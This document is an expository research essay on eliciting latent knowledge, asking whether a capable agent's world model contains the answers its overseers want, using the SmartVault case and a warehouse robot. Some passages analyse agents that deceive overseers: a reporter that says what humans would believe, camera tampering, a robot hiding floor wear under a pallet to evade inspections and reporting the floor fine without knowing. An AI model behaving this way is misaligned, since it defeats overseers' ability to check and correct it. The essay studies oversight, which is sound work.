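# Whether a capable agent's world model contains the answers its overseers want

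## What an agent models and what its overseers ask

An AI agent takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve some goal. Its overseers are the people or institutions that question it to judge or correct what it does, and they often want to know about things the goal leaves out. For example, a warehouse robot might be scored only on the number of parcels it delivers, while the warehouse's managers also ask how worn the floor is, whether someone has left a fire door open, and what the site will look like in five years if the robot carries on as it does now. Whether the robot can tell them depends on how much it had to learn about the building in order to move parcels, which may be less than the managers suppose.

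The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. Developers shape the policy through a reward, a number that rises when the robot does what they want, in this case when a parcel arrives. The robot's world model is whatever inside it lets it predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Some robots have an explicit world model, a map with a simulator attached. In others, it is a pattern in the weights of a neural network that nobody designed or can read directly. Researchers can investigate what such a network represents by training a probe, a small model that predicts some fact (say, whether aisle six is blocked) from the network's internal activity. If the probe also does well on cases outside its training data, the activity carries information about whether the aisle is blocked.

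Overseers ask mostly about what they cannot see. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a variable observable for an agent if the agent receives it directly when it makes a decision, and latent otherwise. An agent can know more than its overseers about what is latent for them because it has sensors they lack, or because it draws better conclusions from the same data. In one of the paper's examples, a human receives all the camera and laser-ranging data that a drone receives, but cannot interpret the laser's point cloud. The drone may have much better guesses about the shape and distance of the objects around it.

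### Why honesty looks nearly free

The drone example suggests an argument that makes honesty seem to require little extra work. An agent that does its job well must have accurate beliefs about the world, and the overseer's question is about the world. So the agent already has the answer, and an honest report takes only a readout, which means putting into words something the agent has computed anyway. Lying would take more work, since a liar needs the true answer as well as the false one. If this is right, developers can demand honesty without giving up much speed or skill.

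*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contains the most persuasive example for the argument. The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. A learned predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. Humans judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage scores best. But footage may show a safe diamond either because the diamond is safe or because someone has taken it and tampered with the camera.

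If the proposed actions lead to tampering, the predictor still has to predict the video correctly, and the video then depends on what the tampering did, no longer on what is in the room. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the predictor is a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each arrow marks that one variable depends on another. It fixes the variables for the early footage and the actions, infers a joint probability distribution over all the others, and outputs the later footage. If tampering is the reason the camera will show a diamond, tampering has to appear somewhere in that distribution. A real network might predict familiar cases with cruder shortcuts, but it is hard to see how it could predict the outcome of an elaborate new plan without tracking the step on which that outcome depends.

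The machine therefore contains an answer to whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. To extract it, Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in words. An honest reporter translates the predictor's variables into human terms. A rival reporter works out what a human would conclude from watching the video and gives that as the answer, which is the same unless the video is misleading. One way to favour the honest reporter is to penalise computation time. The rival has to run through a human's whole chain of inference to answer even one question, whereas the honest reporter can "look up" the answer, reusing inference that the predictor has already done. The honest reporter can also answer earlier. If a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen and the screen rips much later, the honest reporter needs the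 predictor's work only up to the theft, while the rival also needs the later predictions to determine whether the video will reveal it.

Christiano and colleagues found a case where this penalty fails to produce an honest reporter. Friedl and colleagues have proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback contains no mistakes. Both results concern an agent that has the answer but may not give it. The claim that honesty takes little extra work depends on the agent having the answer in the first place.

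A version of the same claim appears in a comment under *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?*, a forum post from 2017 or before. The post asks how many of the AI systems that predict human answers well would keep answering honestly once people began acting on those answers. Its author guessed that the human concept of honesty would take up about one part in three million of such a system's concepts, and tentatively put the honest share of systems at one in a hundred million or more. The commenter thought this was the wrong thing to count, and argued that a malevolent system seeking influence must still work out the correct answer (in the post's setting, what a human would say if asked) to carry out its scheme. The honest system is then "just a subset of the malicious reasoning", one that stops at the correct answer without working out what a different answer could gain. If every step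 of computation has its own adjustable parameter, the honest system is also simpler, because the later steps can be removed. The commenter thought the idea was worth formalising but did not prove it.

Recent work on monitoring language models looks for answers of this kind. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) evaluates an "observer" that has to recover what a model believes when its training pulls it towards saying something else. In 1,500 test cases, the model may shift a moral verdict towards its user's stated view. In another 146 it may change an answer under harmful pressure, and in 40 from coding tasks it may propose to cheat on the tests. The observer always has to find something close to the model's own output, whether a verdict, an answer or a next step, and a model can hardly produce these without computing something about them.

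### Questions off the causal path

Tampering is a favourable case too, because it lies on the causal path to the very thing the predictor has to predict. Add to the vault a strip of floor that no camera shows and that the machinery slowly wears down. Write $A$ for the actions, $T$ for tampering, $V$ for the video and $F$ for the wear on the strip, and suppose that the wear affects nothing else. The predictor has to output the probability of each video given the actions:

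$$P(V \mid A) = \sum_{T}\sum_{F} P(T \mid A)\,P(V \mid T, A)\,P(F \mid A) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid A)\,P(V \mid T, A).$$

The probabilities of the different amounts of wear always add up to one, so the floor drops out of the sum while the tampering stays in. A predictor that is badly wrong about the floor, or has no variable for it, will produce equally good videos. The Bayes net in the SmartVault example infers a value for every variable it contains, which would include the floor if the floor were in it, but that is a simplification for a test case. Training that rewards accurate videos does not reward inference that leaves the videos unchanged, and a limit on computing time favors systems that skip it.

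The warehouse robot is in the same position. A blocked aisle is a decision-relevant variable, a feature of the world whose value or dynamics can change which action best serves the agent's goals. As long as the parcels keep arriving, floor wear is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its goal neither rewards nor penalises.

The difference already shows in the informal tests that Christiano and colleagues use for whether a model "knows" something. Several tests require that the question concern something definite in the world and that the model understand how humans use the words. Floor wear does well on these, because it is as straightforward as any of the narrow questions they consider. Other tests are about the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The fact should matter to the loss, and some feature of the model's computation should track the fact and lower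 the loss by doing so. Floor wear fails these tests. Christiano and colleagues do not offer the tests as necessary conditions, so a robot could know about the floor without meeting them. For instance, it might have picked up the knowledge in earlier training on something else. But the robot can do its job without this knowledge, so the original reason for expecting the knowledge to be there no longer applies.

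The same difficulty applies to the comment under *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?* Honest reasoning may well be part of deceptive reasoning, since a robot that hides damage to the floor from its managers has to model the damage. But an agent can also be indifferent. If a robot's score never depends on the floor, or on what anyone believes about the floor, it has no lie to prepare and need not reason about the floor at all.

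Floor wear can later start to affect deliveries, when ruts make the wheels slip or tip parcels off. A robot that ignores the floor then loses deliveries, and further training will push it towards some estimate of grip. But it needs to know only the grip on its own routes today, while the managers want to know the depth of wear across the whole building because they have to budget for a new surface.

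### Stored, derivable and missing answers

How difficult a question is to answer depends on whether the answer is stored, derivable, or missing. A stored answer is one the agent has already computed, so a readout can recover it. A derivable answer follows from what the agent represents, but the agent has not computed it. A missing answer does not follow from anything in the agent's model, so the agent needs new information to give it.

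Suppose the fire door, when open, swings out across an aisle the robot uses. The robot has to track whether the door is open to plan its route, so it already has the answer to the managers' question. If the door is instead in a corridor the robot never uses, the robot doesn't have the answer, and someone has to go and look. The question is worded the same way in both cases, so the managers can't tell from the wording whether the robot has the answer.

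The wear on the floor is derivable if the robot records its trips, its loads and how often its wheels slip, and if its model includes enough about tyres and concrete to calculate wear from those records. In that case the robot has everything it needs but has not yet calculated the answer. If it lacks either the records or the physics, the answer is missing. The robot might extrapolate the traffic and the wear to predict part of the site's condition in five years, but most of the answer is missing because it depends on future orders, rents and decisions the managers have yet to make, which the robot cannot work out by further reasoning.

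The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues recount for a related purpose, involved both calculation and new information. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, and astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. For a time, then, they had the observations they needed to derive this conclusion, but no one had derived it. In September 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle observed the planet through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree.

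An answer that follows from what an agent has may still take a lot of computation to derive. Christiano and colleagues mention encrypted text, where an AI may have the whole message and still find it prohibitively difficult to recover the original. An agent without the answer can also still give one. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting AI whose wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If a capable agent learns of the fault, it ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from how windy it usually is, or from the temperature and rainfall. This estimate can be its honest best guess (most formal definitions of honesty would count it) and still be wrong about today. Friedl and colleagues therefore say that an agent is in a position to guess correctly only if its observations single out one most likely value and that value is almost always the true one. A robot that has never been near the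 fire door can truthfully report that the door is probably shut, because most fire doors are, but a manager who hears only "shut" will assume the robot observed it.

Their proofs leave much of this out, as they acknowledge. They assume that agents make optimal use of their world models, so an answer an agent can derive is as good as one it has stored. They also assume that the agent and its developers have the same set of variables, which excludes a robot with no variable for floor wear. They ask what an honest answer would be in that case but leave the question open.

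### Translating an answer and computing one

Even when a predictor has stored an answer, reporting it can take a lot of computation. A human thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor may instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A translator then has to search the points for the diamond and pick the matching description, which is easy. Saying how many people are in the room would be far harder if the predictor worked at the level of fundamental fields. Christiano and colleagues think that with ten trillion variables, almost any answer might require looking at a great many of them. Much of their report is about this translation and how training could favor it.

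Translation re-expresses values the agent has already inferred. Computing a new answer also requires inferring values the agent never worked out because its task didn't depend on them. For the warehouse floor, that means estimating load, slip and abrasion over thousands of trips before there is anything to translate. The honest reporter also loses its speed advantage, which came from reusing the predictor's inference. There is no inference about the floor to reuse, so a reporter that simply guesses what the managers would believe may well be faster. The issue here is this additional inference, which would be needed even if translation took no computation.

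## Why an agent can plan well while ignoring most of the world

Working out how worn the floor is takes effort, and decision theory offers a way to calculate what the robot would gain by it. The value of information is the amount by which learning a fact before choosing improves the expected result of the choice. Write $X$ for the unknown fact, $a$ for an action and $U$ for how well things turn out:

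$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, X = x]\right] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a].$$

In the first term, the agent learns the answer and picks the best action for it. In the second, it picks an action without knowing the answer. If the same action is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal, so learning the answer has no value to the agent.

Suppose the robot can drive down aisle six or go round it. Aisle six takes 2 minutes when clear and 10 when blocked, which happens on one trip in five. Going round always takes 5. A robot that doesn't know whether the aisle is clear should drive down it, and will take 3.6 minutes on average. A robot that knows can go round when the aisle is blocked, which lowers the average to 2.6 minutes, so knowing saves one minute a trip. Now suppose that going round takes 12 minutes. Aisle six is then faster even when blocked,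 so knowing about the blockage saves no time, although the blockage still delays the robot by eight minutes. Floor wear is a clearer example of something the robot can ignore, since it changes neither the best route nor the travel time.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which credits the concept of the value of information to Howard (1966), proves that a diagram of causes and effects can show, without any numbers, which facts might be worth something to an agent with one decision to make. The test adds an arrow from a fact to the decision, as if the agent could observe the fact. It then checks whether the fact could still carry information about the agent's utility once the decision and the agent's other observations are known. If it couldn't, the fact is worthless to the agent whatever the numbers are. The worth of a fact therefore depends on what else the agent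 can observe. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the grade, so learning a student's race could help only a predictor that doesn't see the school.

The same diagrams cover side effects. An agent has a reason to influence a variable only if a causal path runs from its action through that variable to its utility. Everitt and colleagues point out that even without such a path, every optimal policy may change the variable in the same way. For example, every good delivery policy wears down the warehouse floor, but the robot has no reason to measure, cause or prevent the wear. People also ignore a great deal. Abel (2019), in *Abstraction and RL*, mentions the exact number and position of glass shards on a floor, which a person probably can't predict and doesn't need to.

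### Five grades of state abstraction

A robot whose model leaves out floor wear treats situations that differ only in wear as the same. Such a model is a state abstraction, which puts states into groups so that the robot plans over the groups. State abstractions are usually studied in a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below one that makes later rewards count for less.

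Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, give the condition under which this loses nothing. Any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group must satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $g$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in g} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in g} T(s' \mid s_2,a).$$

The best policy for the groups is then also best for the full set of states. The sums run over whole groups, so the model never has to predict which member of a group the world ends up in. If wear affects neither reward nor movement, all levels of wear at a given position can form one group.

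Other abstractions keep less information than this. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the proposed methods into five grades, which they restate in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table applies these grades to the warehouse. "Return" means the total discounted reward from some point on. The last column gives a question whose answer is no longer guaranteed at that grade, though a particular model might still contain it.

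| What the abstraction keeps | A question the robot can still answer | A question it may have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and movements between groups | What is the chance that this route ends without a delivery? | How worn is the floor? |
| The expected return of every action under every policy | How many parcels would you deliver under the rule we propose? | What is the chance that this route ends without a delivery? |
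| The expected return of every action if the robot acts optimally afterwards | How many parcels do we lose if you avoid aisle six now? | How many parcels would you deliver under the rule we propose? |
| The best action and its expected return | How many parcels can we expect? | How many parcels do we lose if you avoid aisle six now? |
| The best action | Which way will you go? | How many parcels can we expect? |

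The model in the second row can't answer the question about risk because it keeps only averages. A route that always delivers one parcel and a route that delivers two or none with equal probability have the same expected return under every policy, so the robot may treat them as the same.

Walsh and colleagues report that planning stays optimal with the first four grades and can fail with the last. Their example is a small grid world with a colour and a counter in addition to the agent's two coordinates. One action advances the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter, with a fixed penalty. An abstraction that keeps the value of every action needs the colour and both coordinates. One that keeps only the best action and its value needs just the coordinates, and one that keeps only the best action needs a single coordinate, which is too little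 to plan with. None of the three needs the counter, even though the agent can change it at any time, so the counter is like the floor. Moving up the table gives overseers better answers about reward under more kinds of hypothetical behaviour, but even the top row gives them no information about wear.

Real situations are seldom exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that grouping nearly identical situations reduces performance by only a bounded amount. An agent may therefore also drop variables that matter only slightly to its task. If worn concrete delayed each delivery by a tenth of a second, a robot with limited memory might do well to ignore the wear.

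### Models that agree with the world only on value

State abstraction describes what a model may merge. Value equivalence is a looser requirement, because it lets a model get the probabilities themselves wrong. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, such as a guess at how much reward lies ahead. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ revises the guess by looking one step ahead:

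$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, A)}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right].$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is the action that the policy picks there, $S'$ is the state that follows according to the transition probabilities $p$, and $r$ is the reward. Applying the operator again and again turns any starting guess into $v_\pi$, the true expected return from following $\pi$. A learned model has its own rewards and probabilities, and so its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the model value equivalent to the world, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

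$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Each pair of a policy and a function is a test that the model must pass. Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the acceptable set, and if the tests include every policy and every function, only a perfect model remains. Grimm and colleagues also show that with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the acceptable transition tables form a set of dimension at most $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk)$.

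The managers' question can be put in the same form. Let $v(s)$ be the wear on the floor in state $s$. Applying the Bellman operator to $v$ requires the expected wear after the next step, so a model that passes the test for this $v$ can predict that expected wear. A model that passes only the tests for deliveries may be wrong about it by any amount.

A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), drops the one-step tests and requires only that each policy have the same true value in the model as in the world. Suppose a state splits into parts $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy depends on $x$ alone. The model may then give $y$ any dynamics. If the model has the right values for all policies, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the world. The robot's model could have the floor repair itself overnight or turn to ice and back, and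 the robot would still deliver parcels just as fast.

An agent whose model has limited capacity can plan better if the model ignores details that don't affect value. Grimm and colleagues trained models of restricted size on the same random experience, some to reproduce the observed transitions and others to pass the value tests. In two small navigation and catching tasks, planning worked better with the value-trained models at every size, and the gap was widest for the most restricted models. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns in a similar way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that MuZero's training scores only its predictions of rewards, values and choices of action, not the transitions themselves.

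Some agents have no separate world model, only an estimate of how good each situation is. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed one feature at a time in the game Crafter and recorded how such an agent's estimate responded. They conclude that the estimate reflected the limited supply of reward, the requirements for each achievement and the causes of gaining or losing health, all of which bear on reward. Changing a feature that never affects the return should leave a good estimate unchanged, so this method couldn't recover such a feature even if the agent represented it elsewhere.

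### The robot with and without the floor

Suppose the robot has 10 positions and 2 actions, and the floor has 10 levels of wear. A state is a position together with a level of wear, so there are 100 states. The full transition table has an entry for each combination of present state, action and next state, for a total of $100 \times 2 \times 100 = 20{,}000$ entries. A table that leaves out wear has only 10 states, so it needs $10 \times 2 \times 10 = 200$ entries.

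To compare the plans, write $x$ for position and $w$ for wear, and suppose wear affects neither movement nor reward. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts from $V_0 = 0$ and looks one step further ahead each round. If $V_n$ does not depend on wear, then

$$\begin{aligned}
V_{n+1}(x,w) &= \max_a \Big[ r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V_n(x') \sum_{w'} P(w' \mid x,w,a) \Big] \\
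&= \max_a \Big[ r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V_n(x') \Big].
\end{aligned}$$

Wear drops out of the sum, as it did for the SmartVault's predictor. $V_{n+1}$ does not depend on wear either, and the second line can be computed from the small table. The two robots therefore assign the same value to every position at every round and choose the same actions. An overseer who watches them deliver parcels for a year can't tell which one has a model of the floor.

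More delivery tasks would not help. For 100 states, 2 actions and 2 independent policies, the bound from Grimm and colleagues is $20{,}000 - 200k$ dimensions of freedom, where $k$ is the number of independent functions. It reaches zero only when $k$ is 100. A function that ignores wear is a list of ten numbers, one for each position, so at most ten such functions can be independent. However many delivery tasks the robot takes on, the bound stays at 18,000 or above until some task has a value that depends on wear.

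A model of the floor could be much smaller than the table sizes suggest. The concrete presumably wears by the same rule everywhere, so a robot wouldn't need a full table covering the $10^{10}$ floors that are possible if every position has its own level of wear. It could store the rule in another 200 entries (ten present levels, driven over or not, ten next levels) and keep ten numbers for the current state of the floor. The robot could easily store this much, but it has no reason to, and the same holds for the paint, the lights, the noise next door and every other feature of the building that deliveries don't depend on.

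The small table still predicts how often the robot will pass over each spot, so a manager who knows how concrete wears could use it to estimate the damage. The robot itself does not have that estimate.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested a similar case. In their grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world, but only six matter for the task. The other six describe two lights, one constant and one flickering, and two moving objects. The planner used a perfect simulator to which Wang and colleagues added noise. It succeeded in 97% of episodes both with no noise and with noise on the irrelevant numbers only. When the noise was mainly on the relevant numbers, with almost the same total error, it succeeded in 37%. The design guarantees part of this result, because the planner scores predicted states by the relevant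 numbers alone. A more informative result is that total error predicted success only weakly across 55 models (the rank correlation was −0.25). So a capable planner's model of its whole surroundings may be accurate or very inaccurate.

### What training puts into the model anyway

These results show what an agent can ignore, but whether it does depends on how it learned. In the same study, neural networks that got no training on the irrelevant numbers succeeded in 4% of episodes, compared with 75% for networks trained equally on all twelve. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to simulated states drifting away from anything in the training data. A network that takes a variable as input presumably needs plausible values for it, even if the variable is irrelevant to the task.

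Many world models also learn by reconstructing what the camera sees, which rewards them for keeping every visible detail. A robot with such a model might well store the scratches on the floor. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) studied an environment where each observation showed all four variables of interest, and found that models trained only to reconstruct observations kept all four. But when a large distraction competed for space in the images, the number of variables a probe could recover from the part of the model under study matched the number of independent quantities the model was trained to predict, from one to four. Giving a single target more weight did not add a second variable.

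Another of Vakalis's environments is closer to floor wear. It had a parameter that a model could learn only by combining many observations over time. A simple regression on the training data recovered it well, so the information was there. But probes found no sign of the parameter in any of five models trained to predict the next observation. Tracking it would have reduced their training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added the parameter as a target, the same kind of model learned it, though one of two runs needed a much heavier weight on the target. This was an exploratory result in one artificial environment. But wear also builds up slowly and adds little to any one prediction, so a robot might store the visible scratches and still have no estimate of how fast the floor is wearing out.

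Some designers remove irrelevant detail on purpose. *TaskSense* (2026) filters it out before it reaches the part of the model that predicts change, so that it takes up no capacity. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts the features a model represents into four groups, according to whether the agent can control them and whether reward depends on them. Floor wear would be among the features that the agent can control but that don't affect reward. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes an earlier method, Denoised MDP, that draws the same distinctions but counts only controllable, reward-related features as useful, which excludes side effects.

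### Three ways the wear comes to matter

Floor wear starts to matter for the robot's decisions if worn floors make the robot slip, if the robot gets new tasks, or if its overseers penalise wear and the robot anticipates the penalty.

For today's route, wear matters only if it makes the wheels slip. If they slip from level 8 upwards, the ten wear levels at each position form two groups, which makes 20 states and a table of 800 entries. A robot that plans months ahead also has to distinguish level 2 from level 7, because a floor at level 7 will become slippery sooner. In both cases, the robot needs only as much precision as its choices require. Wang and colleagues found that small errors in predicted positions did no harm, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. A grip sensor could again make the wear level unnecessary for planning today's route, just as including the high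 school made race unnecessary for predicting grades.

New tasks can depend on variables that the old ones ignored. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a logo on a container, which may be irrelevant to whether a cup will spill but essential for identifying a chemical. In Wang and colleagues' grid world, the constant light showed which of two goals was safe in a second task. A model with a noisy version of that light succeeded 97% of the time on the first task but 82% on the second. To account for this problem, Walsh and colleagues keep every feature that any earlier task needed when they carry an abstraction over to new tasks. They warn that these features may not suffice if the earlier tasks were few or the new one is unusual.

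Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that agents meant for many tasks should learn knowledge they can reuse, such as how objects behave and what actions lead to. This is a good reason to expect broader models from more general agents, and there are theorems about how broad the tasks must be. But each task requires the agent to know only what is needed for that task. If the managers ask the robot to order repairs when the average wear passes some limit, it has to know the average but may not know which aisle is worst. If it gets the task only after years of deliveries, it may also not have recorded the data.

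### When overseers penalise the wear

Penalties suggest a more general argument that honesty takes an agent little extra work. Overseers ask about things they care about, and their reactions affect what the agent can achieve, since they can fine it, retrain it or switch it off. A capable agent would therefore have a reason to keep track of whatever they might ask about, including side effects. This argument requires the agent to expect the reaction, either because its training included such penalties or because it can infer that its overseers will object.

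Managers may care a great deal about the floor and still give the robot no reason to learn about it, because the robot also has to expect a reaction large and likely enough to change what it does. Suppose there is an even chance that a strip of floor is weak, meaning that another day's driving will ruin it. The robot loses 3 parcels if it avoids the strip, and the penalty if managers find the strip ruined is equivalent to 20 parcels. If managers inspect the strip with probability 0.1, the expected penalty for driving on a weak floor is 2 parcels. That is less than 3, so the robot should drive on whether or not the floor is weak, and knowing the floor's state has no value. If they inspect with probability 0.2, the expected penalty on a weak floor is 4 parcels. A robot that doesn't know the floor's state should still drive on, losing 2 parcels on average. A robot that knows can avoid the strip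 when it is weak and lose only 1.5 on average, so knowing saves it half a parcel.

Even then, the robot only has to predict the inspection. Suppose inspectors look at three of the ten positions and record each as "fine" or "worn". To foresee when a record will change, the robot has to follow the actual wear at those three positions, so the penalty does produce some knowledge of the floor, but the robot can ignore the other seven. It also has reason to learn when the inspectors come, where they walk and whether they look under pallets. If putting a pallet over the worn strip prevents the penalty as well as a detour does, and takes less effort, the robot needs a better model of the inspectors and can manage with a worse one of the floor. Everitt and colleagues mention the related worry that an advanced system might try to manipulate its overseer, which they describe as an incentive to control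 the overseer's behaviour.

Better inspections narrow the gap. If managers accurately measure the wear in places the robot can't foresee, the robot has to predict the wear across the whole building to predict the inspection results. However, overseers most need an agent's answers about things they cannot check. If the managers have no gauge and rely on the robot's own report, the penalty depends only on that report, and the robot can avoid it by reporting that the floor is fine, without knowing whether it is. The actual wear affects the robot's results only if it might be discovered some other way, perhaps when a shelf tips over. The defence therefore works best where overseers could have found the answer themselves.

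Designers sometimes deliberately make part of the world irrelevant to an agent's reward, for good reasons. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it an incentive to change its users' opinions so that they click more. Their remedy is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences. Changes in opinion then don't affect its reward, so it has no reason to manipulate users. It also has no reason to predict how its posts change their opinions, which its overseers would very much like to know.

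## What theorems prove that capable agents must represent

A robot that only delivers parcels doesn't need a model of the floor. More capable agents might have to know more, and researchers have tried to prove this since at least 1970. Their theorems show that an agent that performs well enough must have a model of its surroundings. If that model covered everything overseers ask about, an agent's competence would be enough to show that it had the answers.

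The best-known early result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system steady, such as a thermostat. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, the proof shows something weaker than the title. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby treat this rule for choosing actions as the regulator's model. But the rule may give the same action in every state. If a shed stays dry as long as its heater is always on, the rule "stay on" works perfectly but contains no information about the weather.

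### Agents that cope with changed surroundings

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a more substantial result about an agent that makes one decision. The agent's utility depends on that decision and on facts about its environment, which is a Bayes net whose arrows run from causes to effects. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or by choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new environment. If it still decides optimally after every change of this kind, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the whole causal graph, and all the probabilities, for the ancestors of its utility, meaning the variables with a causal path to it.

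The proof uses the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose again that aisle six takes 2 minutes when clear and 10 when blocked, that the detour takes 5, and that the robot can't see the aisle before it chooses. The detour is better once the chance of a blockage exceeds 3 in 8. Suppose also that only a forklift can block the aisle, and only when it is on shift. An observer varies how often the forklift is on shift, tells the robot, and watches which route it chooses. If the robot switches to the detour when the forklift is on shift half the time, a forklift on shift must block the aisle with probability 0.75, since half of 0.75 is 0.375, or 3 in 8.

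So when managers ask why aisle six keeps getting blocked, they are asking about something a robot this adaptable must have learned. The result also covers causal relations between variables that the agent never observes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weaker causal links.

Floor wear isn't an ancestor of the robot's utility, so the robot can adapt perfectly without modelling it. The robot may not need to model every ancestor either, which is why the theorem covers only "almost all" environments. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average. Changing it never changes the best decision, though an overseer who worries about bad outcomes might well ask about it.

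The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence any of the environment variables that its utility depends on, as in classifying an image. The recovered model therefore contains nothing that the agent causes, including side effects. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to other tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. But an extended version would presumably still recover only the ancestors of the utility.

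The limit also applies to skilled people. In one of their examples, a doctor who ranks patients by risk moves to a ward where everyone has had a certain treatment. To keep ranking patients well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms. The hospital might also ask what the treatment does to the bacteria in its drains, but the doctor's skill at ranking patients is no evidence that they know the answer.

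### Agents that achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes completely, and a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. A simple goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may also get a list of simple goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several lists. The length of the longest list is the goal's depth. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ at depth $n$ if, on every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

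Richens and colleagues learn about a transition by offering the agent a bet. Whatever it chooses, the agent will have to go to $s$ and take action $a$ there $N$ times. If its very first action is $a$, it wins by arriving in $s'$ at most $k$ times. If its first action is some other action $b$, it wins by arriving there more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier side, so its first action shows which side that is. The observer repeats the question with larger and larger $k$. The agent's choice changes near the median number of arrivals, which is close to $N P_{ss'}(a)$, and dividing by $N$ gives an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability. Its error satisfies

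$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Take an agent that never does worse than the best possible agent on any goal up to depth 101, so that $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0$. For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07.$$

That is a fairly good estimate. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error is at most

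$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999}{100}} \approx 0.0045,$$

which is more than four times the probability itself.

Each attempt adds two simple goals to the list and the opening action adds one, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. An event with probability 0.001 has a 95% chance of not happening in 50 attempts. The agent will therefore bet on "at most $k$" for every $k$, including zero, just as it would if the event were impossible. The same is true of any event with a probability below about 1.4%. Suppose a shelf tips over on one trip in a thousand and the robot makes 200 trips a day. A shelf then falls about every five days, yet the agent would make the same bets if shelves never fell. The depth has to reach about 2,000 before the error bound is as small as the event's probability, and about 200,000 before the bound is a tenth of that probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge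 that an agent with limited depth need not learn rare transitions.

The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals may reveal nothing about transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state. It needs to know only which action makes each goal most likely. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, because every choice is optimal there. A given transition can have any probability from 0 to 1 in such a world, so the agent's policy puts no limit on that probability.

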